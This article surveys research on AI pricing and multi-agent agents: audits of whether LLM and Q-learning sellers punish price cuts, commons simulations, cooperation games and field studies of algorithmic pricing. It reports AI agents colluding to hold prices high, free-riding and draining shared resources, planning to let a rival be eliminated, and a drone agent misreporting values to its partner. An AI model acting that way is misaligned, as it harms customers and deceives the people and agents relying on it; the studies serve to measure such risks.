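*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) argues that collusion requires enforcement. If a seller could undercut without consequences, the high price would last only as long as nobody tried it. Tran and Yu test this by copying a market partway through a run, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and comparing what the other seller does in the copy and in the original. Both versions use the same random numbers, so the forced cut should be the only important difference.

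Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and the forced cut lowers one seller's price to $1.63. In the next round, the other seller will still charge $1.81 if it ignores its rival. If it maximises its current profit, it will drop its price by 5 to 8 cents because it now faces a cheaper rival. If it copies its rival, it will drop its price by the full 18 cents. The response counts as punishment only if it is larger than a profit-maximiser's and the original cut is unprofitable.

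Q-learning sellers passed this test. They cut their prices by 1.3 times the forced cut, which in the example would take the price from $1.81 to about $1.58. The seller that undercut lost money overall. But when Tran and Yu forced a seller to raise its price, the other seller still cut its own. The programs were therefore reacting to any departure from the usual prices rather than specifically to undercutting. Economists disagree about how much of this behaviour counts as punishment.

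Of nine LLMs that received instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have followed about 37% of the cut. Some of its written plans stated this policy, for example "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". When the researchers told it to care only about the current round's profit, it followed the cut about as far as that seller would. When they changed only this part of the instructions in one of the high-priced runs, GPT-5.2 stopped following its plan to match price cuts, although it could still see the plan.

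Even so, GPT-5.2 reached stable, cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs. In another, it settled far above the monopoly price and earned less than it would have under competition. Its average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, but with so few runs the true figure could plausibly be from 0.87 to 1.41. The 21 longer runs by Fish and colleagues gave a ratio of 1.22, within that range. In both experiments GPT-5.2 often charged too much, but the audit casts doubt on whether punishment explains most of the excess.

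The audit also casts doubt on the evidence of punishment from ordinary play. Tran and Yu gave the instructions used by Fish and colleagues to an open model, gpt-oss-20b, but told it to consider only the current round. Its prices followed its rival's about twice as strongly as GPT-4's prices had, even though a seller that ignores future rounds has no reason to punish a rival.

The text the agents wrote was no more reliable. Several models wrote about price wars or retaliation without ever retaliating. The audit can also miss punishment, because it forces price cuts that last only one round. A seller that responds only after several cuts would appear not to punish at all.

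### Four explanations for a high price

Tran and Yu group agents by the reasons for their prices. Some of their clearest examples come from Qwen3-0.6B, a small model they trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. Before training, it charged so far above the monopoly price that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit.

An agent with a *habit* applies a fixed rule and ignores its rival. Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself, learned to add 50 cents to its costs, which happened to be close to the competitive markup of 47 cents. When the researchers multiplied every amount in the market by ten, it still added 50 cents, and its price fell far below the competitive level.

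An agent is *anchoring* when its prices depend on the size of the numbers in its instructions. Without any training, the larger Qwen3-8B had a price index of 1.86 in the original market and 0.98 when all amounts were ten times larger. The change of units has no economic effect, so a genuine equilibrium would have had the same index in both cases.

A *deterred* agent keeps its price high because it has learned that undercutting brings retaliation, but it doesn't retaliate when another seller undercuts it. Qwen3-0.6B became deterred after training against a seller that always copied its last price. Two copies of the trained agent, competing with each other, then each charged $2 and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. Either could have gained by undercutting, because the other would not have retaliated.

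A *punishing* agent responds to a rival's price cut strongly enough to make the cut unprofitable. Qwen3-0.6B sometimes learned to do this from a rival that repeatedly undercut the monopoly price. Two copies again charged about $2 and earned almost exactly the same profits as the deterred pair. Only forced price cuts distinguished the two pairs, because each copy now matched the other's cuts.

| Class | Response to a rival's price cut | What might bring prices down |
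|---|---|---|
| Habit | None | A better pricing rule |
| Anchoring | No more than a profit-maximiser's | Better information about demand, or a different model |
| Deterred | None | A competitor willing to undercut |
| Punishing | Enough to make the cut unprofitable | A change in the agent's objective or in what it can observe |

The remedies differ because the high prices have different causes. If a regulator encourages a new firm to enter and undercut the existing sellers, the firm can win and keep customers when those sellers are habitual or deterred. Sellers that punish undercutting will match the new firm's prices, so it may soon find that undercutting isn't worth it. A rule against retaliation would do nothing about a seller that has misjudged demand. GPT-5.2 stopped punishing after a single sentence of its instructions was changed, but a firm that profits from the punishment has little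 reason to make that change.

The experiments also show that what an agent learns depends heavily on what it happens to try. The rival that kept undercutting Qwen3-0.6B would have stopped for ten rounds if the model had responded with a severe price war, which would have been more profitable than matching the rival's cuts. But in each of nine training runs, the model started a price war at most 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely to learn its value. When the researchers forced price wars into a tenth of its responses, the model learned to wage them in all four runs, though mostly in the kinds of situation where the researchers had forced them. Q-learning programs, which try every price, discovered the price war by themselves in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

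### More sellers, and different ones

Most experiments so far pair two identical sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the number of sellers and how much they had in common, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They ran each arrangement ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping a run early if all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

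Two patient agents settled at $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price. The markup rose to 36% with three agents, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Larger groups also took longer to agree. Two agents needed about 195 rounds on average and four needed 542, while groups of five never settled within 1,000 rounds.

These percentages understate the problem in the larger markets, because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers, and competition between more sellers should lower prices. The demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The monopoly price also changes, to about $2.00, $2.05 and $2.10.

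| Patient sellers | Average price | Reported rise above $1.47 | Rise above the competitive price for that number | Price index for that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Three sellers charged the monopoly price. Adding a fourth and fifth brought prices down a good deal, but even the lowest price any of the five charged in the final round was well above the competitive price.

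Differences between sellers also lowered prices substantially. Prices were 10% above the competitive level, instead of 22%, when one of two agents optimized only for the current round, and 7% above it when one had no access to the other's past prices. Keppo and colleagues found a similar effect when they paired an LLM agent with a Q-learning program that had already learned to play against another Q-learner. The two never settled on a stable price, and the lower of their final prices averaged 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% if it hadn't.

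Giving the two sellers models of different sizes made almost no difference to the prices they reached. A model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 14 billion still reached prices 21% above the competitive level, though they took more than twice as long as a pair of identical models. The larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices and eventually moved close to the larger one's price.

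In a partial repeat of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, differences in patience or information again lowered prices, but not enough to protect customers as they had with the original model. Two patient, fully informed agents charged $2.31, and the mixed pairs still charged $2.00 or more, which is above the monopoly price.

If both sellers charge $2.31, the demand formula gives each a profit of about $23.90, only 7% more than under competition, and nearly two-thirds of customers buy nothing. Sellers colluding successfully would charge less. Keppo and colleagues identified collusion by high, stable prices and didn't force any seller to cut its price, so their results can't show how much of this overpricing, if any, depended on a threat of retaliation.

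### Auctions, quantities and trading

Simulated auctions have produced similar outcomes. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. In a single auction, competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. The average winning bid was only about 77% of that value when the instructions said that lower bids mean higher profits, and about 99% when they said that higher bids win more often. Each version had only 12 runs, but a small change of wording again had a large effect, and the lower bids reduced the seller's revenue.

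Tran and Yu cite studies of two other market forms. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents act as sellers in markets where both buyers and sellers post offers. The agents were more likely to collude when they could message each other. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied Cournot competition in which each agent divides its capacity among several products. The agents came to specialise in different products without being told to divide the market, which reduced the competition each faced.

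Dividing a market can be a form of collusion, but a firm that expects no retaliation may also have reason to specialise, for example if one product is cheaper for it to supply. As with prices, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the firms colluded.

Tran and Yu applied their audit to a trading game in which two traders privately learn what an asset is worth and choose how much to buy or sell. Larger orders move the price against both traders, so a cartel would trade less than competitors do. Q-learning traders reduced their trading 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel's. But when the researchers forced one trader to trade more aggressively, the other didn't respond and the aggressive trader profited. Traders designed to maximize only the current round's profit traded even less.

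A flaw in how the programs learned explained the effect. Random trades by other participants sometimes made a large order lose money even though it was a good choice on average. The program then gave that order a low score and rarely tried it again, so the score stayed low. The effect disappeared when the program also updated the scores of orders it hadn't placed.

LLM traders didn't punish either, unless the researchers told them to. Only two of 140 tests on agents without such instructions showed a statistically significant response, fewer than expected by chance. The traders' apparent collusion depended heavily on the market. Qwen3-8B should have placed much larger orders when there was more random trading to hide them, but it barely adjusted, so almost the same behavior looked extremely competitive in one market and like a cartel's in another.

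### High prices without an equilibrium

The experiments most strongly support the claim that pricing programs can harm customers without being instructed to. Researchers have found prices above the competitive level with different programs, instructions and numbers of sellers. Within the simulation, a customer who pays $1.80 instead of $1.47 loses 33 cents whether the seller is colluding or has misjudged the market.

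There is much less evidence that the programs reach a degenerate equilibrium, because at many of the high prices a seller could have earned more by changing its price. In one test, a Qwen3-8B agent that cut its price for a single round gained nearly four rounds' worth of competitive profit over the next seven rounds. The deterred copies of Qwen3-0.6B could also have gained by undercutting each other. The high prices lasted because the agents didn't explore or had learned not to cut, even though cutting would have been profitable.

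Even the copies of Qwen3-0.6B that punished price cuts did not reach an equilibrium. Because they charged more than the monopoly price, a cut of up to 5% was profitable even when the other copy matched it, though a cut of 20% was not. The copies enforced their high price against a 10% cut in only four of nine training runs, and two of those were borderline. For GPT-5.2, the measured gains from undercutting varied too much to show whether it was profitable.

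Q-learning programs come closest to the theory. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs chose the most profitable strategies, or nearly the most profitable, given how their rivals behaved, and Tran and Yu confirmed that undercutting them costs money. This is good evidence that trial and error can lead sellers to a harmful and self-sustaining pattern that nobody planned. These programs were also the slowest to learn, and their market had the same demand and costs for hundreds of thousands of rounds.

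More capable models could make overpricing either less or more common. In the trading game, GPT-5.5 found the competitive equilibrium almost exactly, both alone and with rivals, so better reasoning may reduce accidental overpricing. But the only LLM that punished price cuts in the pricing game without being told to was also one of the more capable ones tested. A model that understands its market well is better placed to see when threatening retaliation would be profitable.

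## Experiments with shared resources and shared losses

Sellers in the simulated markets harmed customers by cooperating, but in a shared fishery or a team with a common budget, everyone loses when the participants don't cooperate. LLM agents have ruined shared resources in many experiments, and a group can do this for two reasons. Its members may understand the rules and find that restraint isn't in their individual interest, as in the doubling fund, or they may not foresee what their actions will do. Only the first is an incentive failure, and explaining the rules more clearly would fix the second problem but not the first.

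### Fishing a lake empty

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishery version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. Once the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

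If five agents each catch 10 tons a month from a lake holding 100 tons, the remaining 50 tons double back to 100, and after a year each agent has caught 120 tons. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, as many models did, they get only 20 tons each. Across the fishery and two similar scenarios, GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never sustained it that long.

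A selfish agent might overfish deliberately. Near the end, a ton left in the lake becomes two, but if the five agents then split the stock equally, the agent that left it gets back only two-fifths of a ton. This is the same incentive as in the doubling fund, but with five members instead of four. With many months left, restraint can be an equilibrium because the other agents can respond to overfishing.

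Piatti and colleagues traced most of the collapses to a lack of foresight. They added a sentence to the prompt telling agents that if everyone took more than a stated amount, "the shared resources will decrease next month" (quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). Groups then lasted significantly longer. The sentence didn't change the payoffs, so agents that had overfished out of calculated self-interest had little reason to respond to it. But it may also have worked as a moral appeal, since the idea for it came from a theory that people judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it.

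*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares agents' behaviour with a calculated equilibrium. Under the study's standard assumption about the value of the future, players who served their own interests well would have sustained the shared energy reserve. The agents drained it, so selfishness alone can't explain the collapse.

A selfish newcomer can harm a group that has learned restraint. When Piatti and colleagues gave a group of four GPT-4o agents a newcomer told to maximise only its own profit, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

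### A game without a dilemma

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, used a simple check on whether models understand such games. Their models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 7 and left the other player with 2. The models also played a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. A selfish player who understands the harmony game cooperates every time.

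Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated in only about 60% of decisions in the harmony game, where defecting can only lower a player's own score. In one run, GPT-4o wrote that defecting was safer because its partner had a competitive reputation. Some of the defection in other experiments with models of that generation was therefore probably due to confusion.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time. The test is easy because it has a single best choice, and de Melo and colleagues caution that games with several equilibria would be harder. Still, the result suggests that newer models are less likely to defect by mistake, which makes it more important to know what they do when they understand the payoffs.

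### Reasoning and free-riding

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that reasoning makes models selfish. Seven copies of a model played a version of the common fund for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. The operator multiplied contributions by 1.6, so if all seven shared one fund, each contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to its giver. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. The prompts didn't suggest a goal, so each model had to decide whether to favour its own tokens or the group's.

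| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share giving 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before answering, gave less than the others. Only o1-mini behaved much as theory predicts for selfish players, and its contributions fell to zero. It wrote that giving 0 tokens "allows me to maximize my own payoff". The o3-mini agents at low and medium effort mostly kept giving about 10 tokens whatever happened.

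The o3-mini agents contributed more at higher reasoning effort. Yet the high-effort agents earned less than the 40 tokens each would have kept in the degenerate equilibrium, where nobody contributes, rewards or punishes, so they did worse than competent free-riders would have. Punishment is the only action in this game that destroys tokens, taking one from the punisher and three from the target.

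Later comparisons cast doubt on reasoning as the main cause. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and knowing which company made a model was more useful for predicting its cooperation than knowing its reasoning ability. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a similar period.

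Affonso's data also include two models tested with and without extended reasoning. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it. These pairs show almost no effect of reasoning, and they are better evidence about it than comparisons between different models, which also differ in size and training.

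How often a model cooperates also depends on the game and the prompt, so its cooperation rate in one game is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly everything in the experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues. It also cooperated at least 99.5% of the time in a public goods game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), where it answered without explicit reasoning. But in Affonso's games it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22.2% after its partner had defected. No familiar strategy cooperates more after defection than after cooperation.

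Behaviour in the last round shows more clearly whether a player is calculating, because other players can no longer punish it for defecting. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. De Melo and colleagues found that in the last round GPT-5.2 always defected, even against a generous partner, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with a generous partner. Agents that defect only at the end could keep a shared fund full as long as none of them knew when it would close.

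Both studies paired their newest models with partners that followed fixed strategies, so neither shows how a group of these models would behave when every member can adapt.

### Changing only who bears the loss

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim gives all agents the same role and the same right to take from the resource. Real teams are usually less equal, and their rules may decide who suffers when the group fails. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) tested the effect of such rules by changing only the part of the prompt that stated who would bear the consequences of a failure, while keeping the agents and their task the same.

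Three agents hold 12 units of resources between them and have three rounds to put a required amount into a common fund. Whatever they contribute stays there. If the fund is still short after the last round, all remaining agents are eliminated, which stands for something like a shutdown. Chen compared five rules for what happens when an earlier round ends short:

- Under *all-or-nothing*, there is no penalty until the end.
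- Under *random*, the game eliminates one agent by chance.
- Under *vote*, the agents choose whom to eliminate.
- Under *poorest*, the agent with the fewest remaining resources is eliminated.
- Under *richest*, the agent with the most is eliminated.

An eliminated agent's resources are lost to the group.

Suppose the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units, the threshold is 10 and the poorest agent bears the loss. The two richer agents can contribute 5 each in the first round, and everyone survives. If all three give nothing at first, the agent with 1 unit is eliminated, and the other two contribute 5 each in the second round. This sacrifice is stable because no agent could have done better by acting differently alone in the first round. None had enough to reach 10 alone, and a richer agent that gave nearly everything would have become the poorest and been eliminated.

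The two survivors gain no resources from the sacrifice, since together they give up 10 units either way. The same rules permit a good equilibrium and a bad one, as in the threshold fund. Under Chen's standard prompt, the agents' goal was to survive and become the richest, so they had a reason to welcome a rival's elimination.

Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 thresholds to make 228 contexts. Seven groups of agents, each based on a different model, played every context under every rule, for 33,924 games in total. The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated.

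| Model | All-or-nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Changing only the rule moved the death rate by 22 to 58 percentage points, with the smallest change for GPT-4.1 nano and the largest for Claude Haiku 4.5. Chen concludes that there is no safe default. Gemini 3 Pro did best when the richest agent was at risk, but four of the other models did worst under that rule.

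On these averages, the conclusion depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, because all-or-nothing was the safest rule for the other six models. The exception is still important because the only models that failed under all-or-nothing were Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the most capable of the seven. The rule invites free-riding, since agents that wait lose nothing until the end. A designer who tested it only on cheaper models would have seen no deaths.

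Putting the poorest agent at risk was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any context. Under that rule, a poorest agent was eliminated in 30% to 87% of games, depending on the model.

### Naming the loser

Chen then tested the effect of the sentence that names who will bear the loss. GPT-5.1 agents played single-round games in 17 contexts, with and without that sentence. When the rule named the poorest agent, that agent was eliminated in 81% of games, compared with 22% when the rule named nobody. Removing the name raised average contributions from 29% of the threshold to 129%.

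Chen attributes the difference to the prominence of the named agent, because the payoffs were the same in both versions. But with the sentence deleted, agents also no longer knew who would be eliminated if the fund fell short, and an agent that might be eliminated has a good reason to help fill it. The result therefore fits ordinary self-interest too. So does the result over three rounds, where the poorest agent's elimination rate without the name was back up to 65%. In most of their written reasoning after a first elimination, the agents tried to infer the hidden rule from it.

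Some of the deaths in Chen's games come from miscalculation rather than well-calculated sacrifice. Chen quotes one agent's plan as an explicit case of exploitation. The agents in that game had 0, 2 and 10 units, and the threshold was 12. The agent intended to give nothing so that the poorest would be eliminated, then contribute 12 units in the last round and survive alone. No agent in the game had 12 units, so the one with the plan would have died too. The death rates include both mistakes like this and stable sacrifices such as the one with 1, 5 and 6 units.

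### Groups that write their own rules

Chen's agents couldn't talk to one another or change the rules. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues found that communication reduced overuse by 21%. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents in a GovSim fishery propose laws written as short computer programs, preview their effects and pass them by majority vote. A law could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish a round and starved once its catch and savings fell short.

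When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without a starvation from 52.5% to 75%. After Rehm's correction for multiple comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell to 56 units, which allows a sustainable catch of 28, enough for four agents but not five. No group without laws lasted 12 rounds without a starvation, and only 2.5% of self-governing groups did.

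The agents often proposed expelling someone, but these laws passed only 1.6% of the time when the preview named the victim. Self-interest explains part of this. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own expulsion laws 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% of the time when Qwen was the agent named. In a controlled test with one fixed law, approval was 8% when the preview named the victim and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later round.

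Naming the agent that would bear the loss protected it in Rehm's experiment but endangered it in Chen's. This may be because Chen's agents could sacrifice another agent by doing nothing, while Rehm's had to vote to do so.

Extended reasoning helped more groups survive the harsh version, raising the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, but all 11 successful groups had expelled members. Groups given a starting treasury of 100 units had the same success rate, but 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The shortfall at the lake's lowest capacity is only 7 units a round, so 100 units could cover it for the whole game if the agents agreed to share them.

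### Agents in everyday jobs

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave agents small versions of commercial and office tasks. In one test, three sellers competed for ten rounds, with the sale going to the lowest price. They could message each other, but the prompts didn't mention collusion. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more, against a cost of 10. This happened in one of five runs with the basic prompt, none of five when the prompt also advised valuing long-term returns, and three of five when it added a patient personality. Unlike Tran and Yu, Huang and colleagues didn't force a seller to cut its price, so these high prices could reflect strategy or habit.

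In another test, agents A, B and C each needed to run a six-hour job and then a four-hour job on the same processor. The first 20 hours were cheap, and after that no agent could afford its second job. An agent that finished a job could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B, sometimes describing C as an ally. When this favour was free, A and C tended to use all 20 cheap hours to finish both their jobs, leaving B unable to finish.

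Huang and colleagues classify this as monopolisation, but the original order would have produced less overall. The three first jobs would have taken 18 hours, leaving too little cheap time for anyone's second job. The alliance finished two agents' work, the most that 20 hours allow. When using the power cost $80, typically only A finished. Whether the alliance counts as an incentive failure depends on whether the system is supposed to complete work or give everyone equal access.

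A similar problem arose in a test with two drones. One drone saw the value of every location and reported the values to the other, which chose first. Both were instructed to maximise the team's score first and their own second. Over eight trials, the first drone misreported an average of 56.2% of the values. In the example Huang and colleagues give, it made the best location look poor each round and then took it, collecting 8 points to its partner's 4. This lowered the partner's score, but the team's total of 12 was still the highest possible. (The labels for true and reported values in that example appear to be swapped, since the agents' choices and the accompanying explanation make sense only the other way round.)

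The computing test is a clearer incentive failure. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8 units a round. If requests added up to more than 20, each agent received its request multiplied by

(20 ÷ total requests)².

If every agent asks for 4 units of computing power, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, it gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. Asking for 8 maximizes an agent's share in the current round whatever the others do, but if every agent asks for 8, each gets 2, half of what they would get if they all asked for 4.

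The agents in Huang and colleagues' test asked for too much under all three prompts, even though they saw the resulting cuts each round. Telling them to prioritize avoiding overload reduced the excessive requests but didn't eliminate them. Each prompt had only five rounds, so the test can't show whether requests would have settled at the equilibrium or somewhere below it.

Huang and colleagues report that warnings were often not enough to stop conduct that was still rewarded. Their task-sharing test suggests that a warning might help more when the options are similarly appealing. Three agents had five rounds to divide three steps of a project, one each, and the project failed if any step remained unclaimed. When the steps were about equally appealing, three of six runs failed without a warning, and one of six failed when the agents were told explicitly that unclaimed steps would make the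 project fail. With the same warning, two of three runs failed when one step had a very low reward, and all three failed when two steps did.

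## Field data on markets run by algorithms

Researchers who study real markets have records of prices and trades, sometimes for every petrol station in a country or every message that reaches a stock exchange. They usually can't force a seller to cut its price and watch what its rival does, as they can in a simulated market, and they may not know the sellers' costs or even which sellers use software.

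### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report each price change in real time to a public authority, which passes the data on to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. The policy was meant to help drivers find cheap fuel. But rival stations see the prices too, so a station that undercuts its neighbours can expect them to notice quickly.

Pricing software that learns from data became widely available to these stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station priced. Clark and Ershov (2023) list the four markers they used in a summary of the study: how many times a day the station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it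 reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, the researchers used a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most breaks came in the summer of 2017.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading, because a well-run station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. Economists handle this with an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the choice but has no other link to the result. The instrument here was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology. By this estimate, adoption raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by about 15%.

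Assad and colleagues found that pricing software raised margins only at stations with competitors nearby. If it did so simply by predicting demand better, it should also have helped stations without them. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put the rise at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station adopted it. A notice from the research institute MSI for a 2024 talk by Ershov gives 30% (MSI, 2024).

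Some of the estimates changed a good deal between the January 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) and the accepted paper:

| | 2021 draft | Accepted paper, as Clark and Ershov summarise it |
|---|---|---|
| Markers of adoption | 3 | 4 |
| Share of stations counted as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Average rise in margins after adoption | About 9% | About 15% |
| Rise where all local stations adopted | 38% (two-station markets) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

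The local result hardly changed from the draft, which makes it more credible than the average. In the draft it was 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. Margins did not change where only one of two stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

The draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. This delay is more consistent with programs that slowly learn not to compete than with programs that forecast well from the start. After adoption, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price rise. A seller maximising only its current profit would tend to follow rises as well, so this asymmetry is some evidence that the stations deterred undercutting, though weaker evidence than a forced price cut would provide. The data end in December 2018, so a pair that adopted in mid-2017 would have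 had higher margins for only about the last six months.

The instrument is the weakest part of the argument. If a brand changed its pricing policy in 2017 for reasons unrelated to software, many of its stations would show breaks at the same time, and the method would attribute any rise in margins to software. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software firm.

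Swedish data provide a partial check, because economists there had detailed information on which station used which algorithm from 2021 to 2023. Simpler rule-based programs were very common, but only a handful of stations used AI. On average, the AI stations had somewhat lower margins, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. With so few of them, the data can't show what happens when all the stations in a local market adopt AI, which is the case that mattered in Germany.

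### A faster rival can raise both prices

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that simple pricing rules can raise prices when sellers differ in how often they reprice, even if no program learns to retaliate. In hourly prices from five large online retailers, they found that each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, that the intervals differed between retailers, and that the faster retailers appeared to follow rules based on rivals' prices. They also told the UK competition regulator about a service that sells different repricing speeds, responding to competitors within 90 seconds for $249 a month or hourly for $79.

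The two-seller pricing game from the simulated markets shows how this works. In that game, both sellers set their prices at the same moment. Suppose instead that one has to fix its price for the whole round, while the other sees that price and responds at once with whatever earns it the most. The slow seller now knows that a cut would win few customers, because its rival would cut too, and that a rise would lose fewer than usual, because its rival would also charge more. Using the same demand formula and 100 potential customers, the outcome is:

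| | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally fast | $1.47 each | 47 each | $22.30 each |
| Slow seller | $1.64 | 37 | $23.70 |
| Fast seller | $1.54 | 54 | $29.40 |

Prices move about a quarter of the way toward the monopoly level, and both sellers earn more than before, although neither threatens or punishes the other. The slow seller would like to be the fast one, but matching its rival's speed would only take it back to $22.30, so it has no reason to pay for the faster service and the difference in speed can last.

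*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay, 2022) treats higher prices caused by pricing speed as a distinct kind of harm, since they require no collusion and the features responsible are already in use at retailers such as Amazon and Walmart. The step from data to harm is weak because the hourly prices establish that retailers differ in pricing speed, but the conclusion that speed raises prices comes from a model of how they compete.

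### Online sellers and firms hiring for AI pricing

Pricing software at first lowered prices on online marketplaces. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* followed sellers before and after they began using repricing tools. Adopters cut their own prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by almost 10%. Most of the tools simply undercut the cheapest competitor.

The companies selling these tools then developed "resetting" strategies to escape the price wars. Suppose two sellers undercut each other a cent at a time, from $20 down to $15, and one of them raises its price back to $20 overnight. If the other's rule is to charge a cent less than its competitor, its price automatically rises to $19.99, and the undercutting starts again. Musolff finds that resetting leads competitors to raise their prices.

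Software vendors designed this movement toward higher prices, so it isn't quite drift. The same kind of tool can help or hurt customers, depending on which rule its users pick. Sellers also choose when to adopt the tool, so those who were about to compete harder might have made some of the initial price cuts without it.

Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, cover far more of the American economy in much less detail. They can't see the software either, so they count a firm as adopting AI pricing if it advertises a job that requires AI skills and mentions "pricing", a method described in their 2024 working paper. The share of pricing jobs that require AI skills has grown more than tenfold since 2010. The Kansas City Fed reports that when a firm's share of such jobs rose by one percentage point, its growth over the whole period was typically higher by 0.3% for markups,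 over 1% for sales and nearly 3% for employment.

Larger, more productive firms were more likely to advertise for AI pricing staff, and a firm that does so may be growing for other reasons. A higher markup also doesn't imply weaker competition. A cartel raises its markup by selling less, whereas these firms expanded, though perhaps at competitors' expense. Adams and colleagues explain the pattern without collusion, using a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn what its customers will pay.

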